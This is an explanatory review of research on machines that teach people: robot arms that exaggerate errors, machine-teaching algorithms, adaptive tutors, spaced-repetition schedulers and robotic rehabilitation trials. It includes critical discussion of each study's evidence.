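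A robot can infer little from a single command about which of these people is at the controls. The bell curve for the first person has a standard deviation of 0.58, so the robot would have to average about 15 commands at that distance to shrink the noise to the size of the lag. Different beliefs can also produce the same command. A person who thinks the arm is twice as responsive and lags by about 0.14 also pushes with 0.82 at one unit from the goal. At two units, however, this person pushes with about 1.50 and the first person with 1.64, so the robot can tell them apart using recordings from several distances.

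The linear and quadratic assumptions apply to the arm and the person's goals, but they don't restrict the learning rule, which is represented by a transformer. At each step, the transformer receives the position, the command and the resulting position, and outputs the person's next estimate. For the arm, this estimate is four numbers: the responsiveness in each of three directions, and the lag. Because the Riccati equation has known derivatives, the software can calculate how a small change in the transformer's weights would change the probability of the recorded commands, and so train the transformer like other neural networks.

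Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found small examples in which a machine could infer more about what a person wanted by watching them learn than by watching someone whose behaviour had settled and was optimal apart from random errors. They also found that the machine could infer preferences poorly if its model of the person was wrong.

How much a machine can infer about a learner depends heavily on what it assumes about the noise in their choices. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) considered an observer who knows only that a learner's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. They proved that the observer can find the learner's best option, but that no method is guaranteed to recover how much the learner values the others. If someone tries several kinds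 of film and settles on thrillers, their choices need not reveal how much they like comedies. If the learner is noisily optimal and their estimates converge on the truth, the observer can recover these values from how often the learner picks each option. These results concern preferences, but the arm's software assumes the same kind of noise when it infers people's beliefs about physics, so it will infer the wrong beliefs if their errors don't follow the assumed pattern.

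### Planning the lesson

Blending a person's commands with a robot's, as the arm's software does, is called *shared autonomy*. Because each has a weight of 0.5, the software must issue a command 0.10 weaker than the person's to hold the arm back by 0.05. When the aim is teaching, the reward at each step is:

reward = −(person's estimate − truth)² − (executed command − person's command)²

The first term penalises the person's error and the second penalises the robot's intervention. The reward has no term for reaching the goal or following the path, so it penalises spoiling a movement no more than improving it by the same amount, and spoiling it may teach the person more.

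The learner in the earlier worked example starts with an estimate of 0 and corrects 20% of the error on each trial. With this reward and an unlimited run of trials, the best plan for teaching them adds a lag of about 35% of the remaining error in their estimate to the arm's true lag. The person sees a lag of 0.203 on the first trial and 0.165 on the fifth, while the true lag stays at 0.15. After five trials their estimate is 0.119, compared with 0.101 without teaching. The exaggeration shrinks as the person learns, so the robot doesn't need to be told when to stop.

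A small change to the reward can produce the opposite behaviour. *Human-robot cooperative movement training* (2007) describes a robot that helped people step at a desired height despite a virtual impairment. Its objective was also a weighted sum of two squares, but the squared terms were the error in the person's step and the robot's force. A robot that minimises errors in movement will lift the leg, whereas one that minimises errors in belief may push it down if that teaches the person faster.

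When the learning rule is a transformer, no formula gives the best plan. Tian and colleagues instead used the learner model to simulate interactions and trained the robot's policy on them by trial and error, with a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Because the policy trains only on these simulations, nothing in its training would correct the model if it were wrong about how people react to some action, and the policy may come to depend on that mistake.

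### Simulated learners

Tian and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people, whose hidden estimates they could check. The two tasks were the arm and Lunar Lander, a simple computer game in which the player fires engines to keep a spacecraft upright and has to learn how strongly they tilt it.

They simulated a gradient learner and a threshold learner for each task. The threshold learner also followed the gradient but ignored observations that called for only a small adjustment. For each combination of learner and task, they fitted a transformer to 50 demonstrations as the learner model. The robot intervened at random in these demonstrations so that they covered many different experiences.

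As training led the fitted models to assign higher probability to the simulated people's commands, the models also predicted those people's hidden estimates more accurately, even though training never used those estimates. A robot that planned with the fitted model taught about as well as one that planned with the true learning rule, and it corrected the simulated people's estimates much faster than a robot that did nothing or one that intervened at random.

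In three of the four combinations, the robot stopped intervening once the person's estimate was close enough to the truth. With the threshold learner and the arm, it never stopped. This learner ignores small errors, so they stop learning from ordinary experience while their estimate is still slightly wrong. The reward still penalises the remaining error, so the robot keeps intervening. The robot could also keep intervening with a real person who had learned the arm well enough for their purposes. One remedy would be to stop penalising errors below some tolerance.

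These simulations were a favourable test. The simulated people were noisily optimal, as the method assumes, and they knew the goal. The results show that the method can recover a learning rule when its other assumptions hold, and the only way to find out whether they hold was to try it on people. (The paper's other simulations, in which the robot changed people's goals and preferences, raise different problems.)

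### Ten people and a robot arm

Twelve people supplied the data for the learner model and ten others took part in the test. All 22 came from the campus community, were aged 18 to 34 and had technical backgrounds, and only three were women.

In the test, each person moved the arm over a table by pointing with an index finger in front of a webcam. They had to reach four goals in order, tracing a diamond. After practising with the normal arm, they used two "new" robots, which were really the same arm with a software lag added in one direction or the other. Only one of the two taught them, and the order and directions varied between people. Each person did three demonstrations of about a minute with each robot, and practised again with the normal arm in between to reset their expectations.

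The exaggerated lag made people's first movements stray further from the path, but their later movements were closer to it than those of people learning alone, who kept weaving around the diamond. In the one session that Tian and colleagues plotted in detail, the person's commands and the executed ones differed early on and gradually came to match.

The researchers measured progress by the squared distance between the person's command and the best command for the arm's true physics at each moment. On average, people came closer to the best command with the teaching robot (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). A difference this large would be very unlikely if the teaching had no effect.

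On a questionnaire, participants rated their improvement and their understanding of the arm about the same with both robots (p = 0.689 and p = 0.299, respectively). Tian and colleagues had predicted higher ratings for the teaching robot, and suggest that the sessions were too short for people to feel a difference. That could be right, but a questionnaire given to ten people could also easily miss a real difference, or there may have been little extra understanding to notice. Whether it is acceptable to teach people in a way they don't notice is a separate question.

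### Better commands without better understanding

The robot kept half of the control throughout the experiment, and Tian and colleagues report no test without its help, so the participants may have learned nothing extra. When the software holds the arm back, people see it fall short and push harder, and the best command for an arm with a lag is also a harder push than a beginner would give. People who only reacted to what they saw would have scored better during the exaggeration, even if they went back to their old habits as soon as it stopped. Tian and colleagues' objection to earlier research therefore applies to their own result.

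If people had learned more, the teaching robot's advantage should have been larger in the second half of the session, after the exaggeration. The test for such a change gave p = 0.098, above the usual 0.05 cut-off, and the researchers didn't analyse the two halves separately. They established only an average difference over the whole session.

Even that difference may be less certain than the p-value suggests. Ten people each tried both robots, which gives ten comparisons and would normally leave nine degrees of freedom (roughly, the independent pieces of evidence available for estimating the noise). The reported test has 19. The paper describes the direction of the lag as a random effect but doesn't mention the person, so the test seems to have counted several measurements from the same person as independent. The effect could well survive a stricter analysis.

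The learner model had a more basic weakness. In the simulations, it was trained on random interventions by the robot, but the twelve people who supplied the real data all learned without any intervention. The transformer therefore had no training data on how a person responds to an exaggerated lag, the main thing the robot later showed people, so the planner had to rely on the transformer's extrapolation. The better commands suggest that the extrapolation wasn't badly wrong for a short session with people much like those in the training data. They don't show that it would work for, say, a patient with a tremor or an older person who had never used a gesture interface.

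The study also used one average model for all ten participants, regardless of how fast they learned. Its report gives only averages for the main measure, so readers cannot tell whether anyone got worse.

Tian and colleagues warn that if a person's errors are systematic rather than random, such as those from thinking only a moment ahead, the transformer will account for them by distorting its estimate of the person's beliefs. The robot may then influence the person in unintended ways.

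Suppose someone knows that the lag is 0.15 but is cautious, and always pushes 0.10 less than would be best. In the example above, they push with 0.87 instead of 0.97 when they are one unit from the goal. The model doesn't account for caution, so its estimate of the lag they believe in is only 0.05. The robot then exaggerates the lag to correct a belief that was already right. The person's commands will look perfect only when they believe the lag is 0.25, because that mistake cancels their caution. The study would count this as a success because it uses commands to measure understanding. Asking the person "How far will the arm fall short if you push this hard?" would reveal the false belief.

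### What exaggeration does in other experiments

The idea of teaching by exaggeration is much older than this study, and other experiments give better evidence that it works. In *Robot-enhanced motor learning*, Emken and Reinkensmeyer (2005) had people walk on a treadmill while a robot pushed on one leg. People gradually learned to anticipate the push. The researchers fitted a learning model to each person and used it to decide how much to strengthen the push, which they did only briefly. This reduced the time people needed to learn to predict the normal push by about 26% on average.

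The saving was smaller than the models had predicted. Emken and Reinkensmeyer think this was probably because people's learning parameters changed during the training. If so, the robot has to fit a separate model to each person and keep updating it.

Exaggeration can also help people with injuries. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (2009) describes experiments in which a robot exaggerated the curve in stroke survivors' reaching movements. Once the robot stopped applying force, they moved straighter than after training that reduced the curve, but the improvement may have been temporary.

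*Error Fields* (2023) reports that many tasks benefit mildly from exaggerated errors, but too much exaggeration harms learning, and people adapt less to errors that are very large or seem spurious. The simple learning rule doesn't include this limit, so only the penalty on intervention would restrain how much a planner using it exaggerated errors.

*Influence of error-augmentation on the dynamics of visuomotor skill acquisition* (2024) adds that exaggerating errors affects fast and slow learning processes differently. The table shows why this matters for the arm, using the two-rate model with the values that Smith and colleagues fitted to reaching movements. It compares a learner who always faces the true disturbance with one for whom the robot doubles it on the first two trials. Each figure is the share of the true disturbance that the learner cancels.

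| Stage | Honest: slow | Honest: fast | Honest: total | Exaggerated: slow | Exaggerated: fast | Exaggerated: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 trials | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| After 5 trials | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| After 8 more trials without error | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

After two trials, exaggeration doubles the person's compensation, but nearly nine tenths of the gain is in the fast process and soon disappears. The lasting gain is about 0.02, which is still almost a third more than honest practice leaves behind. Exaggeration therefore does help in this model, but a test during or just after the lesson would greatly overstate the benefit. The values come from a different task, and people may learn an arm's lag differently. Even so, a session of a few minutes can't separate lasting learning from the fast kind that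 fades.

### What has followed since 2023

No published study seems to have replicated the experiment with people. Later studies have changed the method or tested parts of the idea separately.

Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) dropped the explicit learner model in *Proximal State Nudging*. They object that earlier work, including that of Tian and colleagues, made strong assumptions, such as linear-quadratic dynamics for the learner. This is slightly unfair, because the learning rule in Tian and colleagues' 2023 method is a neural network, but the method does need those assumptions to infer people's beliefs from their commands.

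Srivastava and colleagues estimated how much the robot's help would improve a person's results from each situation, rather than modelling beliefs. If help makes no difference, the situation is either too easy or too hard for the person to learn much from. The software steers people towards situations where help makes a large difference, and is designed to help less once they are there. This method needs data on how people perform with and without help. It doesn't need a theory of how they learn, but it does assume that they learn most where help makes the most difference.

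Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on 60 people in two simulated driving tasks, with 30 people per task and ten for each kind of practice. Participants drove unassisted before and after practising. In the racing task, lap times improved about five times as much after practice with the method as after practice with ordinary shared autonomy. People who practised alone improved their lap times even more, but they crashed over twice as often during practice and gained less in smoothness and similarity to an expert. Srivastava and colleagues call these the first human studies of a shared-autonomy planner that supports learning. The robot-arm experiment was arguably first, but it had no unassisted tests. The driving studies' unassisted tests took place in the same session as the practice, so they don't show whether the skills lasted.

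Kamboj and colleagues kept an explicit learner model and fitted it to each person. In their experiment, 36 people learned to move a cursor with a hand exoskeleton while the software continuously estimated each person's skill, without a separate session to fit the model first. The software chose which target came next but did not change the physics of the task. People learned about 23% faster than with a random order of targets, and 17% faster than with a rule that kept sending them to the targets they were worst at. Nobody seems to have combined this continuous tracking with exaggeration.

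*Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026) provides better evidence that robot-related teaching can last, though it used a different method. In a study with 20 people, augmented reality was used to train novices to demonstrate tasks to a robot. Two months later, the trained people had received no further training, but robots that learned from them succeeded more often at new tasks than robots that learned from untrained people, by 24 percentage points when avoiding obstacles and 39 when handling unfamiliar fruit. The software didn't exaggerate anything or plan through a fitted learning rule, so the result is little evidence for or against the 2023 method. It does show that a delayed test without help is practical in this field.

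People may also work out what a robot is doing and stop responding as intended. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had 45 people online and ten in a driving simulator meet a robot car 36 times. The car was meant to slow them down, and it planned each meeting separately using a fixed model of how drivers react. This worked at first, but by the end people yielded less often or avoided the car altogether. Those in the simulator had practised alone until they drove consistently well, so better driving probably doesn't explain the change.

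Those drivers had a reason to resist, since they lost points by slowing down, whereas a person learning to use an arm would normally want to be taught. But the arm's planner assumes that people attribute all the lag to the arm. Someone who used it for weeks might notice that it became sluggish whenever they made mistakes. From then on they would have to guess how much of the lag was real, and might learn less from an exaggerated movement than from one that showed the true lag.

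## How does a machine teacher choose what to show or set next?

Unlike the robot arm's software, which changed the physics of the task, most teaching programs can only choose the next example, question or review. Computer scientists call the problem of making that choice *machine teaching*. It is the reverse of machine learning, in which a program searches for the rule behind the data it is given. A machine teacher starts with the rule and searches for the data that will lead a particular learner to it.

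### Two examples instead of a hundred

Suppose a learner has to locate a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within a range 0.01 wide. Items below the cut-off are white and items above it are black. If the cut-off is 0.37 and the examples are random, the learner has to wait until one falls just below 0.37 and another just above it. A hundred random examples lie about 0.01 apart on average, so this takes on the order of 100 examples.

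A learner who can ask questions does much better. If they ask about 0.5 and the answer is "black", the cut-off must be in the lower half. Asking about 0.25 halves the range again, and after seven questions the range is 1/128 wide, or about 0.008. A teacher needs only two examples, a white item at 0.365 and a black one at 0.375, because they already know where the cut-off is.

Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, starts from this problem and gives a general formulation. The teacher picks the set of examples that minimises:

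learner's error after the examples + effort of teaching with them

Effort can be measured as a fixed amount per example, or by anything else that makes a lesson hard to give or follow. The teacher may only show examples and can't just say "0.37". This restriction makes sense for skills such as telling bird species apart, which experts often can't put fully into words, though it would be silly for a single number.

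The effort term affects which examples the teacher chooses. For a learner who has trouble telling similar items apart, Zhu sets the effort to a constant *c* divided by the distance between the two examples. With error measured by the logarithm of the remaining range, the best distance is *c*. If *c* is 0.05, the teacher shows 0.345 and 0.395. Closer examples would pin down the cut-off more precisely, but the learner would struggle to tell them apart.

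The best examples can also be unrepresentative. Take the earlier Bayesian learner, whose starting estimate of the robot arm's lag is 0 and weighs as much as four observations, when the true lag is 0.15. For this kind of learner, Zhu's solution is:

average of the examples = truth + (starting weight / number of examples) × (truth − starting estimate)

With six examples, the average should be 0.25, which brings the learner to exactly 0.15. Six unexaggerated examples would leave the learner at 0.09. The robot arm exaggerated its lag for much the same reason.

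The best number of examples for this learner is 1/(2 × effort per example) minus the number of observations the learner's starting belief is worth. If the effort per example is 0.05, the best number is six. At the same effort, it is zero for someone whose starting belief is worth ten or more observations, because the examples would change that person's mind too little to justify the effort.

Zhu calls this teacher "almost omnipotent" because it knows the target, the learner's starting beliefs and how the learner will react to any example. This learner treats the examples as random draws. One who knows that a helpful teacher picked them can infer more, and might need only a single item at 0.37 if they realise that it marks the cut-off. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, note that hand-picked examples work best when learners know they were chosen in order to teach. If the examples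 were random, a learner who made this assumption would mistake an arbitrary item for the cut-off. Zhu also points out that an adversary could use the same mathematics to mislead a machine learning system.

### Learners who make mistakes and forget

The two-example lesson works only if the learner drops every rule that an example contradicts. Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, modelled a less tidy learner, who sticks with one rule until an example contradicts it and then jumps at random to another, favouring rules that have fitted the examples so far. Whenever an example contradicts a rule, the model multiplies that rule's weight by:

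1 / (1 + exp(α × the rule's confidence in its wrong answer))

With α at 2, a rule with a confidence of 1 keeps 12% of its weight and one with a confidence of 0.1 keeps 45%. Two examples beside the cut-off are no longer enough for this learner, because rules that put the cut-off slightly too high or too low are only slightly wrong about those examples and keep nearly half their weight.

Finding the smallest set of examples for such a learner is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve large cases quickly. Singla and colleagues' algorithm instead adds one example at a time, choosing whichever removes the most weight from rules that make many errors. They proved that it never needs many more examples than the smallest set that reaches a somewhat stricter target. Its lessons started with easy examples and moved on to harder ones, although the algorithm doesn't explicitly require that order.

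The researchers tested these lessons on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. They had 780 workers sort drawings of two invented insect species, 300 tell butterflies from moths, and 520 pick out an endangered woodpecker. To learn which rules people might use in the butterfly task, they first had 60 workers label 160 photographs and inferred a rule for each worker from the labels. In the main experiment, workers guessed the label of each teaching example and then saw the right answer. Afterwards they classified 10 or 16 new images without feedback.

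Taught workers did better on the new images than untaught ones in all three tasks (p < 0.001 for insects and woodpeckers, p = 0.01 for butterflies). This mainly shows that practice with feedback helps. Comparing the algorithm's examples with random ones is a fairer test of the theory, and the evidence that the algorithm's examples worked better is weaker (p = 0.05 for insects, p = 0.07 for woodpeckers). The researchers report no such test for butterflies. They compared group averages, which left few data points, so the tests could easily have missed a real advantage.

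Patil, Zhu and colleagues came closer to testing the cut-off example in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*. They had 600 people learn to sort lines into two categories by length, with the cut-off halfway along the range. Each person saw 20 lines with feedback and then sorted 60 without it.

In the learner model, people judge a new line by comparing it with the lines they remember, and a capacity parameter controls how much of that memory they can use at once. The researchers fitted the model to an earlier experiment and made a second version with ten times the capacity. They compared four training sets. One had two clumps of lines far from the cut-off, one had two clumps close to it, one spread the lines evenly, and one was random.

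| Training set | Predicted error, limited memory | Predicted error, high capacity | People's test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumps far from the cut-off | 0.245 | 0.216 | Better than random |
| Evenly spread | 0.261 | 0.216 | Better than random |
| Random | 0.332 | 0.262 | |
| Clumps near the cut-off | 0.397 | 0.216 | Worse than random |

The clumps near the cut-off are the earlier two-example lesson repeated ten times. They are a perfect lesson for the high-capacity learner, but people learned less from them than from random lines. Poor eyesight doesn't explain this, because 97% of participants could tell the two lengths apart side by side.

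This may be because, in the model, a new line resembles both categories when the remembered lines are all much alike. With the fitted values, someone trained on the near clumps would misjudge a line nine tenths of the way up the range about a third of the time. If the clumps were two tenths and eight tenths of the way up instead, the error rate would fall to about 4%.

The comparison with random lines is not entirely fair, because people trained on those lines sometimes got feedback that contradicted the cut-off. People trained on the near clumps always got consistent feedback and still did worse. Everyone took the test straight after training, so the study doesn't show how long the advantage lasts.

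### Fixed and adaptive lessons

The order of examples may not matter for a learner who remembers everything. Balbach and Zeugmann's *Teaching Randomized Learners with Feedback* develops a theory in which order can matter, and the best lesson depends on how much the learner remembers and whether the teacher can see their guesses.

A teacher gains nothing by watching many of the learners in these theories. For example, if a person starts with an estimate of 0 and always corrects 20% of the error, the teacher can calculate every later estimate before the lesson begins. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (Chen, Singla and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for learners who drop any rule the examples contradict and choose among the rest by a fixed order of preference. Watching can help when the learner's next guess depends on their current one and the teacher can't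 predict which of several equally attractive guesses they will make.

Chen and colleagues tested this with a game in which people had to find one or two hidden rectangles on a grid. At each step, the teacher revealed whether one cell was inside or outside a hidden rectangle, and the player redrew their own rectangles to fit. In a first study of 215 people, players tended to change their drawings as little as possible. The game may have encouraged small changes by letting players drag the edges of their rectangles.

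Another 200 people played five rounds each, with a teacher that adapted to their drawings, one that followed a standard non-adaptive method, or one that picked cells at random. The adaptive teacher needed the fewest cells overall. Its advantage was large when players started with two rectangles and the answer was one. A cell marked "outside" may only make the player shrink the extra rectangle. The adaptive teacher can then pick its next cell from what remains of that rectangle, while a fixed sequence has to rule out every cell the rectangle originally covered. When the answer was two rectangles, the non-adaptive method did nearly as well.

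Adapting can backfire if the teacher looks only one step ahead. *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples* (Wang, Singla and Chen, 2021) studies learners who ask their own questions. The teacher answers each question and adds a contrasting example, such as a similar item with the opposite label. The researchers constructed cases in which always giving the most informative example available left the learner worse off than having no teacher. The learner's question limits which examples the teacher can give, and each example changes what the learner asks next. A teacher that planned the whole exchange and could choose any example would never slow the learner down.

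### Planning when the learner's beliefs are hidden

A real teacher can't see what a student believes and has to spend time finding out. *Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning* (Rafferty, Brunskill and colleagues, 2016) models this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) whose hidden state is what the student currently believes. The teacher can show an example, set a quiz question without giving the answer, or ask a question and then give the answer. A quiz question gives the teacher information about the student but teaches the student nothing. Each action takes time, and the aim is for the student to master the concept as soon as possible.

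A quiz can save time when the teacher is unsure whether a student has understood the last step. In a made-up example, there is a 70% chance that the student has understood, explaining the step again takes 20 seconds, and moving on too early wastes 60 seconds later. Moving on at once wastes 0.3 × 60 = 18 seconds on average. A five-second quiz, followed by an explanation only if the student needs it, takes an average of 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 11 seconds. If the chance of understanding is 95%, moving on wastes an average of 3 seconds and the quiz takes 6, so the teacher should skip the quiz.

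The real planner makes the same kind of comparison over several steps. It samples possible actions, simulates the student's answers and its own later actions, and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. The number of possible futures grows exponentially, so it looks only a few steps ahead.

Rafferty and colleagues used two concept-learning tasks. In one, people worked out which number each letter stood for. In the other, they worked out a rule for a set of numbers, such as "odd numbers" or "numbers between 15 and 25". The researchers planned lessons using models of three kinds of learner: one who keeps no memory of earlier examples, one who remembers them but holds a single guess, and one who weighs all the possible answers at once. Experiments with people showed that planned lessons can speed up learning on both tasks compared with a baseline.

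It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from planning ahead. Brückner and Nioche (2020), in *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, rebuilt the system and repeated the simulations, but not the experiments with people. Their results for the letter task mostly matched the original. In the number task, planned lessons beat random ones but had no clear advantage over a simpler rule that always chose the most informative action. Both tasks are short, and planning may matter more in a long course where topics build on each other.

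### Deciding when to review

People eventually forget facts they have learned, so a teacher also has to decide when to review them. Many flashcard programs use hand-made rules, such as reviewing a card once its predicted chance of recall falls below a threshold. *Unbounded Human Learning* (2016) instead models a collection of flashcards as a queue for the learner's limited time.

Tabibian, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing human learning via spaced repetition optimization*, derived a schedule from a forgetting model close to Duolingo's. Their planner minimises the sum over time of two penalties, one for forgetting and one for frequent reviews:

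(1 − chance of recall)² + q × (review rate)²

The solution is very simple:

review rate = (1 − chance of recall) / √q

Suppose *q* is 1 and time is measured in days. For the earlier word with a half-life of two days, the chance of recall one day after a review is 71%, so the program should review the word at a rate of 0.29 times a day. If the word isn't reviewed again, the rate rises to 0.75 by the fourth day. The forgetting model doesn't account for spacing, but this schedule still tends to space reviews out because the rate falls to zero right after each one.

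Tabibian and colleagues looked for evidence in two weeks of Duolingo records covering about 12 million study sessions. Users often ignored the app's suggested review times, and some happened to follow a pattern close to the derived schedule. Those users forgot more slowly than those whose timing was closer to a uniform or threshold schedule. However, nobody assigned the schedules at random, and people who return at well-spaced times may differ in other ways, such as motivation.

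Upadhyay, Lancashire and colleagues ran a randomised trial with about 50,700 people in Germany who were using an app to prepare for the written driving test (*Large-scale randomized experiments reveals that machine learning-based instruction helps people memorize more*, 2021). The app selected the questions, but users decided when to study. For one group, an algorithm based on Tabibian and colleagues' formula favoured questions the user was most likely to have forgotten. A second group saw easier questions first, and a third saw random ones.

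After accounting for how long and how often people studied, the researchers found that the algorithm's group remembered the material about 69% longer. The group's typical forgetting rate was about 48% lower than with random questions and 40% lower than when easier questions came first.

The size of the effect is less certain than such a large trial would suggest. The researchers excluded 32,445 people who used the app for less than two days, because no schedule can do much for someone who is cramming. But people in the algorithm's group were more likely than the others to quit in those two days. After all the exclusions, the analysis covered 15% of the algorithm's group, 17% of the random group and 22% of the group that saw easier questions first. If the algorithm drove away people with poor memories or little patience, those who stayed would have done better whatever questions they saw.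 The trial also measured recall in the app, not driving test results.

### When the learner model is wrong

An optimal plan is optimal only for its learner model, as Patil and colleagues' near clumps showed. One remedy is to test each lesson against several learner models before using it. Patil and colleagues' far clumps have the lowest predicted error for learners with limited memory and tie for the lowest for learners with high capacity. A designer who did not know which model was right could therefore have picked the best lesson without testing any learners.

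Often no single lesson is best under every model of the learner. The table shows the error after six examples for the earlier learner, who starts with a lag estimate of 0 when the true value is 0.15. Each column gives the learner's starting belief a different weight, measured in observations.

| Average lag shown | Worth 1 observation | Worth 4 observations | Worth 10 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
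| 0.15 (honest) | 0.021 | 0.060 | 0.094 |
| 0.20 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.075 |
| 0.25 (optimal for 4) | 0.064 | 0.000 | 0.056 |

Compared with honest examples, the plan that is perfect for the middle learner triples the error of the most open-minded one. A designer who wants to minimize the largest error would still show 0.25, while one who wants no learner to end up worse off than with honest examples would show 0.20. A designer can't work out mathematically which aim is better.

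Brückner and Nioche ran this kind of test on the POMDP teacher, pairing each learner model with each kind of simulated student. No model was clearly best for planning. When the teacher planned lessons for the most sophisticated student, it tended to overestimate what the others knew, and it didn't detect the mismatch.

Assuming that learners are noisy also helps. In Singla and colleagues' simulations, the students had α values of 1, 2 or 3, and a teacher that assumed any value from 1 to 5 did about as well as one that knew the right value. A teacher that assumed no noise did much worse. Chen and colleagues' adaptive teacher also did well in simulations where the learner often jumped to a random guess, because it could observe each jump and respond.

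A designer can also search for a good lesson without a learner model, by trying many lessons on people. Lindsey, Mozer and Huggins did this in *Optimizing Instructional Policies*, testing many versions of a lesson on a few people each instead of two or three versions on many people. Each result is noisy, but together the results show how learning changes across the range of versions and where the best one lies. The researchers say this needs no more participants than an ordinary comparison of two lessons.

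This approach suits short lessons with a few adjustable settings. It would be much harder to use for teaching reading, for example, where the order of thousands of words might matter. In *Learning to Read through Machine Teaching*, Sen, Cooper Borkenhagen and colleagues (2020) looked for the best order of 10,000 practice words, about as many as a child would meet in 80 early books. They couldn't try every order, so they chose how often each word should appear at the start and end of training, and shifted gradually from one mix to the other. These sequences taught a neural network to pronounce new words better than sequences based on how common each word is. The researchers didn't test them on children, and a child who learns differently from the network could do worse with them than with an ordinary reading scheme.

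## Do robot coaches help people learn physical skills?

Unlike a teacher who only chooses examples or review dates, a robot can do part of the task for the learner, by pushing their hand along the right path or turning a steering wheel at the right moment. This help improves performance during practice, but it can leave people with less skill once it stops.

### The guidance problem

Researchers call this idea the *guidance hypothesis*. Schmidt set it out in 1991, arguing that guiding feedback helps people who use it to reduce their errors but harms those who come to rely on it. There are now similar worries about students who let chatbots do their work.

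Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994), in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, tested the hypothesis on people practising movements to a target. Some received physical guidance and others were only told their results. In each group, some people received this feedback often and others received it less often as practice went on. People who had frequent physical guidance did worst on a later retention test, which measures what they can still do after practice ends. On a transfer test, which changes the task or its conditions, people who had received either kind of feedback often made the least accurate movements.

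The learning rule for the robot arm suggests one reason. Suppose a person starts with an error of 1 and, on each trial, corrects 20% of the error they see. If a robot removes most of the error before they see it, they have little to learn from. The table compares four kinds of practice over ten trials.

| Practice | Error seen on trial 1 | Error seen on trial 10 | Error without help afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
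| No help | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Robot removes 80% of the error | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Help fades steadily from 90% to none | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Robot doubles the error | 2.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

By trial 10, the person with constant help looks about as good as the person without any, but their error is six times as large once the robot stops. The person with fading help looks worse than both at trial 10, but their error after the robot stops is between the other two. Doubling the error works best here only because the rule, unlike people, responds to huge errors the same way as small ones.

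In this model, any help slows learning, and fading the help only reduces the slowdown. But real help can teach in ways the model leaves out, such as by showing someone what the right movement feels like, or by letting a novice driver who would have crashed at the first bend practise the second. In the experiment in *It Pays to Go Off-Track*, people learned to trace a curve better when a device amplified their errors, though the paper also gives another argument for preventing errors, which is that people may remember their wrong movements and repeat them.

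### Who benefits from guidance

Whether a robot's help does more good than harm seems to depend on the task and the learner. *Haptic training* (Basalp, Wolf and Marchal-Crespo, 2021) reviews 40 studies in which healthy people trained with robots that guided or disturbed their movements. It includes only studies with a control group and a test after training.

For simple movements, the robots' forces generally added nothing to ordinary practice. For complex movements, the forces usually worked better than practice without guidance. But they worked only about as well as visual feedback during the movement, and at best as well as feedback afterwards, so a screen could often have replaced the robot.

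Basalp and colleagues found that guidance was most useful for learning when to move, and disturbance for learning where to move. *A robotic wheelchair trainer* suggests that guidance helps timing because a push on the joystick can show a driver exactly when to begin a turn and when to straighten up. In *Real-time motion force-feedback system with predictive-vision for improving motor accuracy*, golf novices learned swing timing from a robot and still had it seven days later. The split between timing and position isn't strict, though. Bouchard, Corriveau and Milot (2015), in *Comparison of haptic guidance and error amplification robotic trainings*, note that both guidance and amplified errors have improved young adults' timing.

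The review also concludes that guidance suits beginners, but some of the evidence for this is weak. In a reaching study and a rowing study, only the guided groups became significantly more accurate in position. But they had started out less accurate than the other groups, so they had more room to improve, and no group was significantly better than another on the delayed test. A study of toddlers learning to drive is more convincing, because toddlers guided by a robot made smaller errors than unguided toddlers on a transfer test and kept their improvement on a delayed test.

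By contrast, *Learning a locomotor task*, an earlier paper on robotic walking training, finds little evidence that people learn more with robotic guidance than by practising without it. Basalp and colleagues found no studies of experts, so whether robot coaches help them remains an open question.

### Rehabilitation robots

The largest trial described here found no clear benefit from robot training after a stroke, although the case for physical help is much stronger for people who may be too weak to practise a movement alone. *Robot assisted training for the upper limb after stroke (RATULS)* (Rodgers, Bosomworth and colleagues, 2019) reports on 770 people in the UK with moderate or severe arm problems, who were randomly assigned to three groups. One group trained with a robot for 45 minutes, three times a week for 12 weeks. Another spent the same time with therapists, repeatedly practising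 everyday tasks. The third received only the usual care, which the other two groups also received.

After three months, 44% of the robot group had improved by a worthwhile amount on a test of gripping, pinching and moving the arm, compared with 50% of the therapist group and 42% of the usual care group. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of such an improvement were 1.17 times as high with the robot as with usual care. The plausible range was 0.70 to 1.96, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. The robot improved some measures of impairment, such as how well people could move the arm, but it didn't improve how well they used the arm or managed daily activities. The therapist group did better than the robot group at daily activities.

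Smaller trials had more promising results. Rodgers and colleagues cite a 2018 review of 45 trials, which found that robots improved arm function by 0.32 standard deviations (the usual spread of scores in a group). Another review found that robots were no better than the same amount of ordinary therapy. Much of the benefit may therefore come from extra practice, with or without a robot.

The results for walking are somewhat better. Mehrholz, Kugler and colleagues estimate in *Electromechanical-assisted training for walking after stroke* (2025) that treating nine patients with walking machines prevents one of them from depending on others to walk. They recommend further trials on how long any benefit lasts. According to a summary by the medical reference service Epocrates, the machines probably don't increase average walking speed and don't increase walking capacity.

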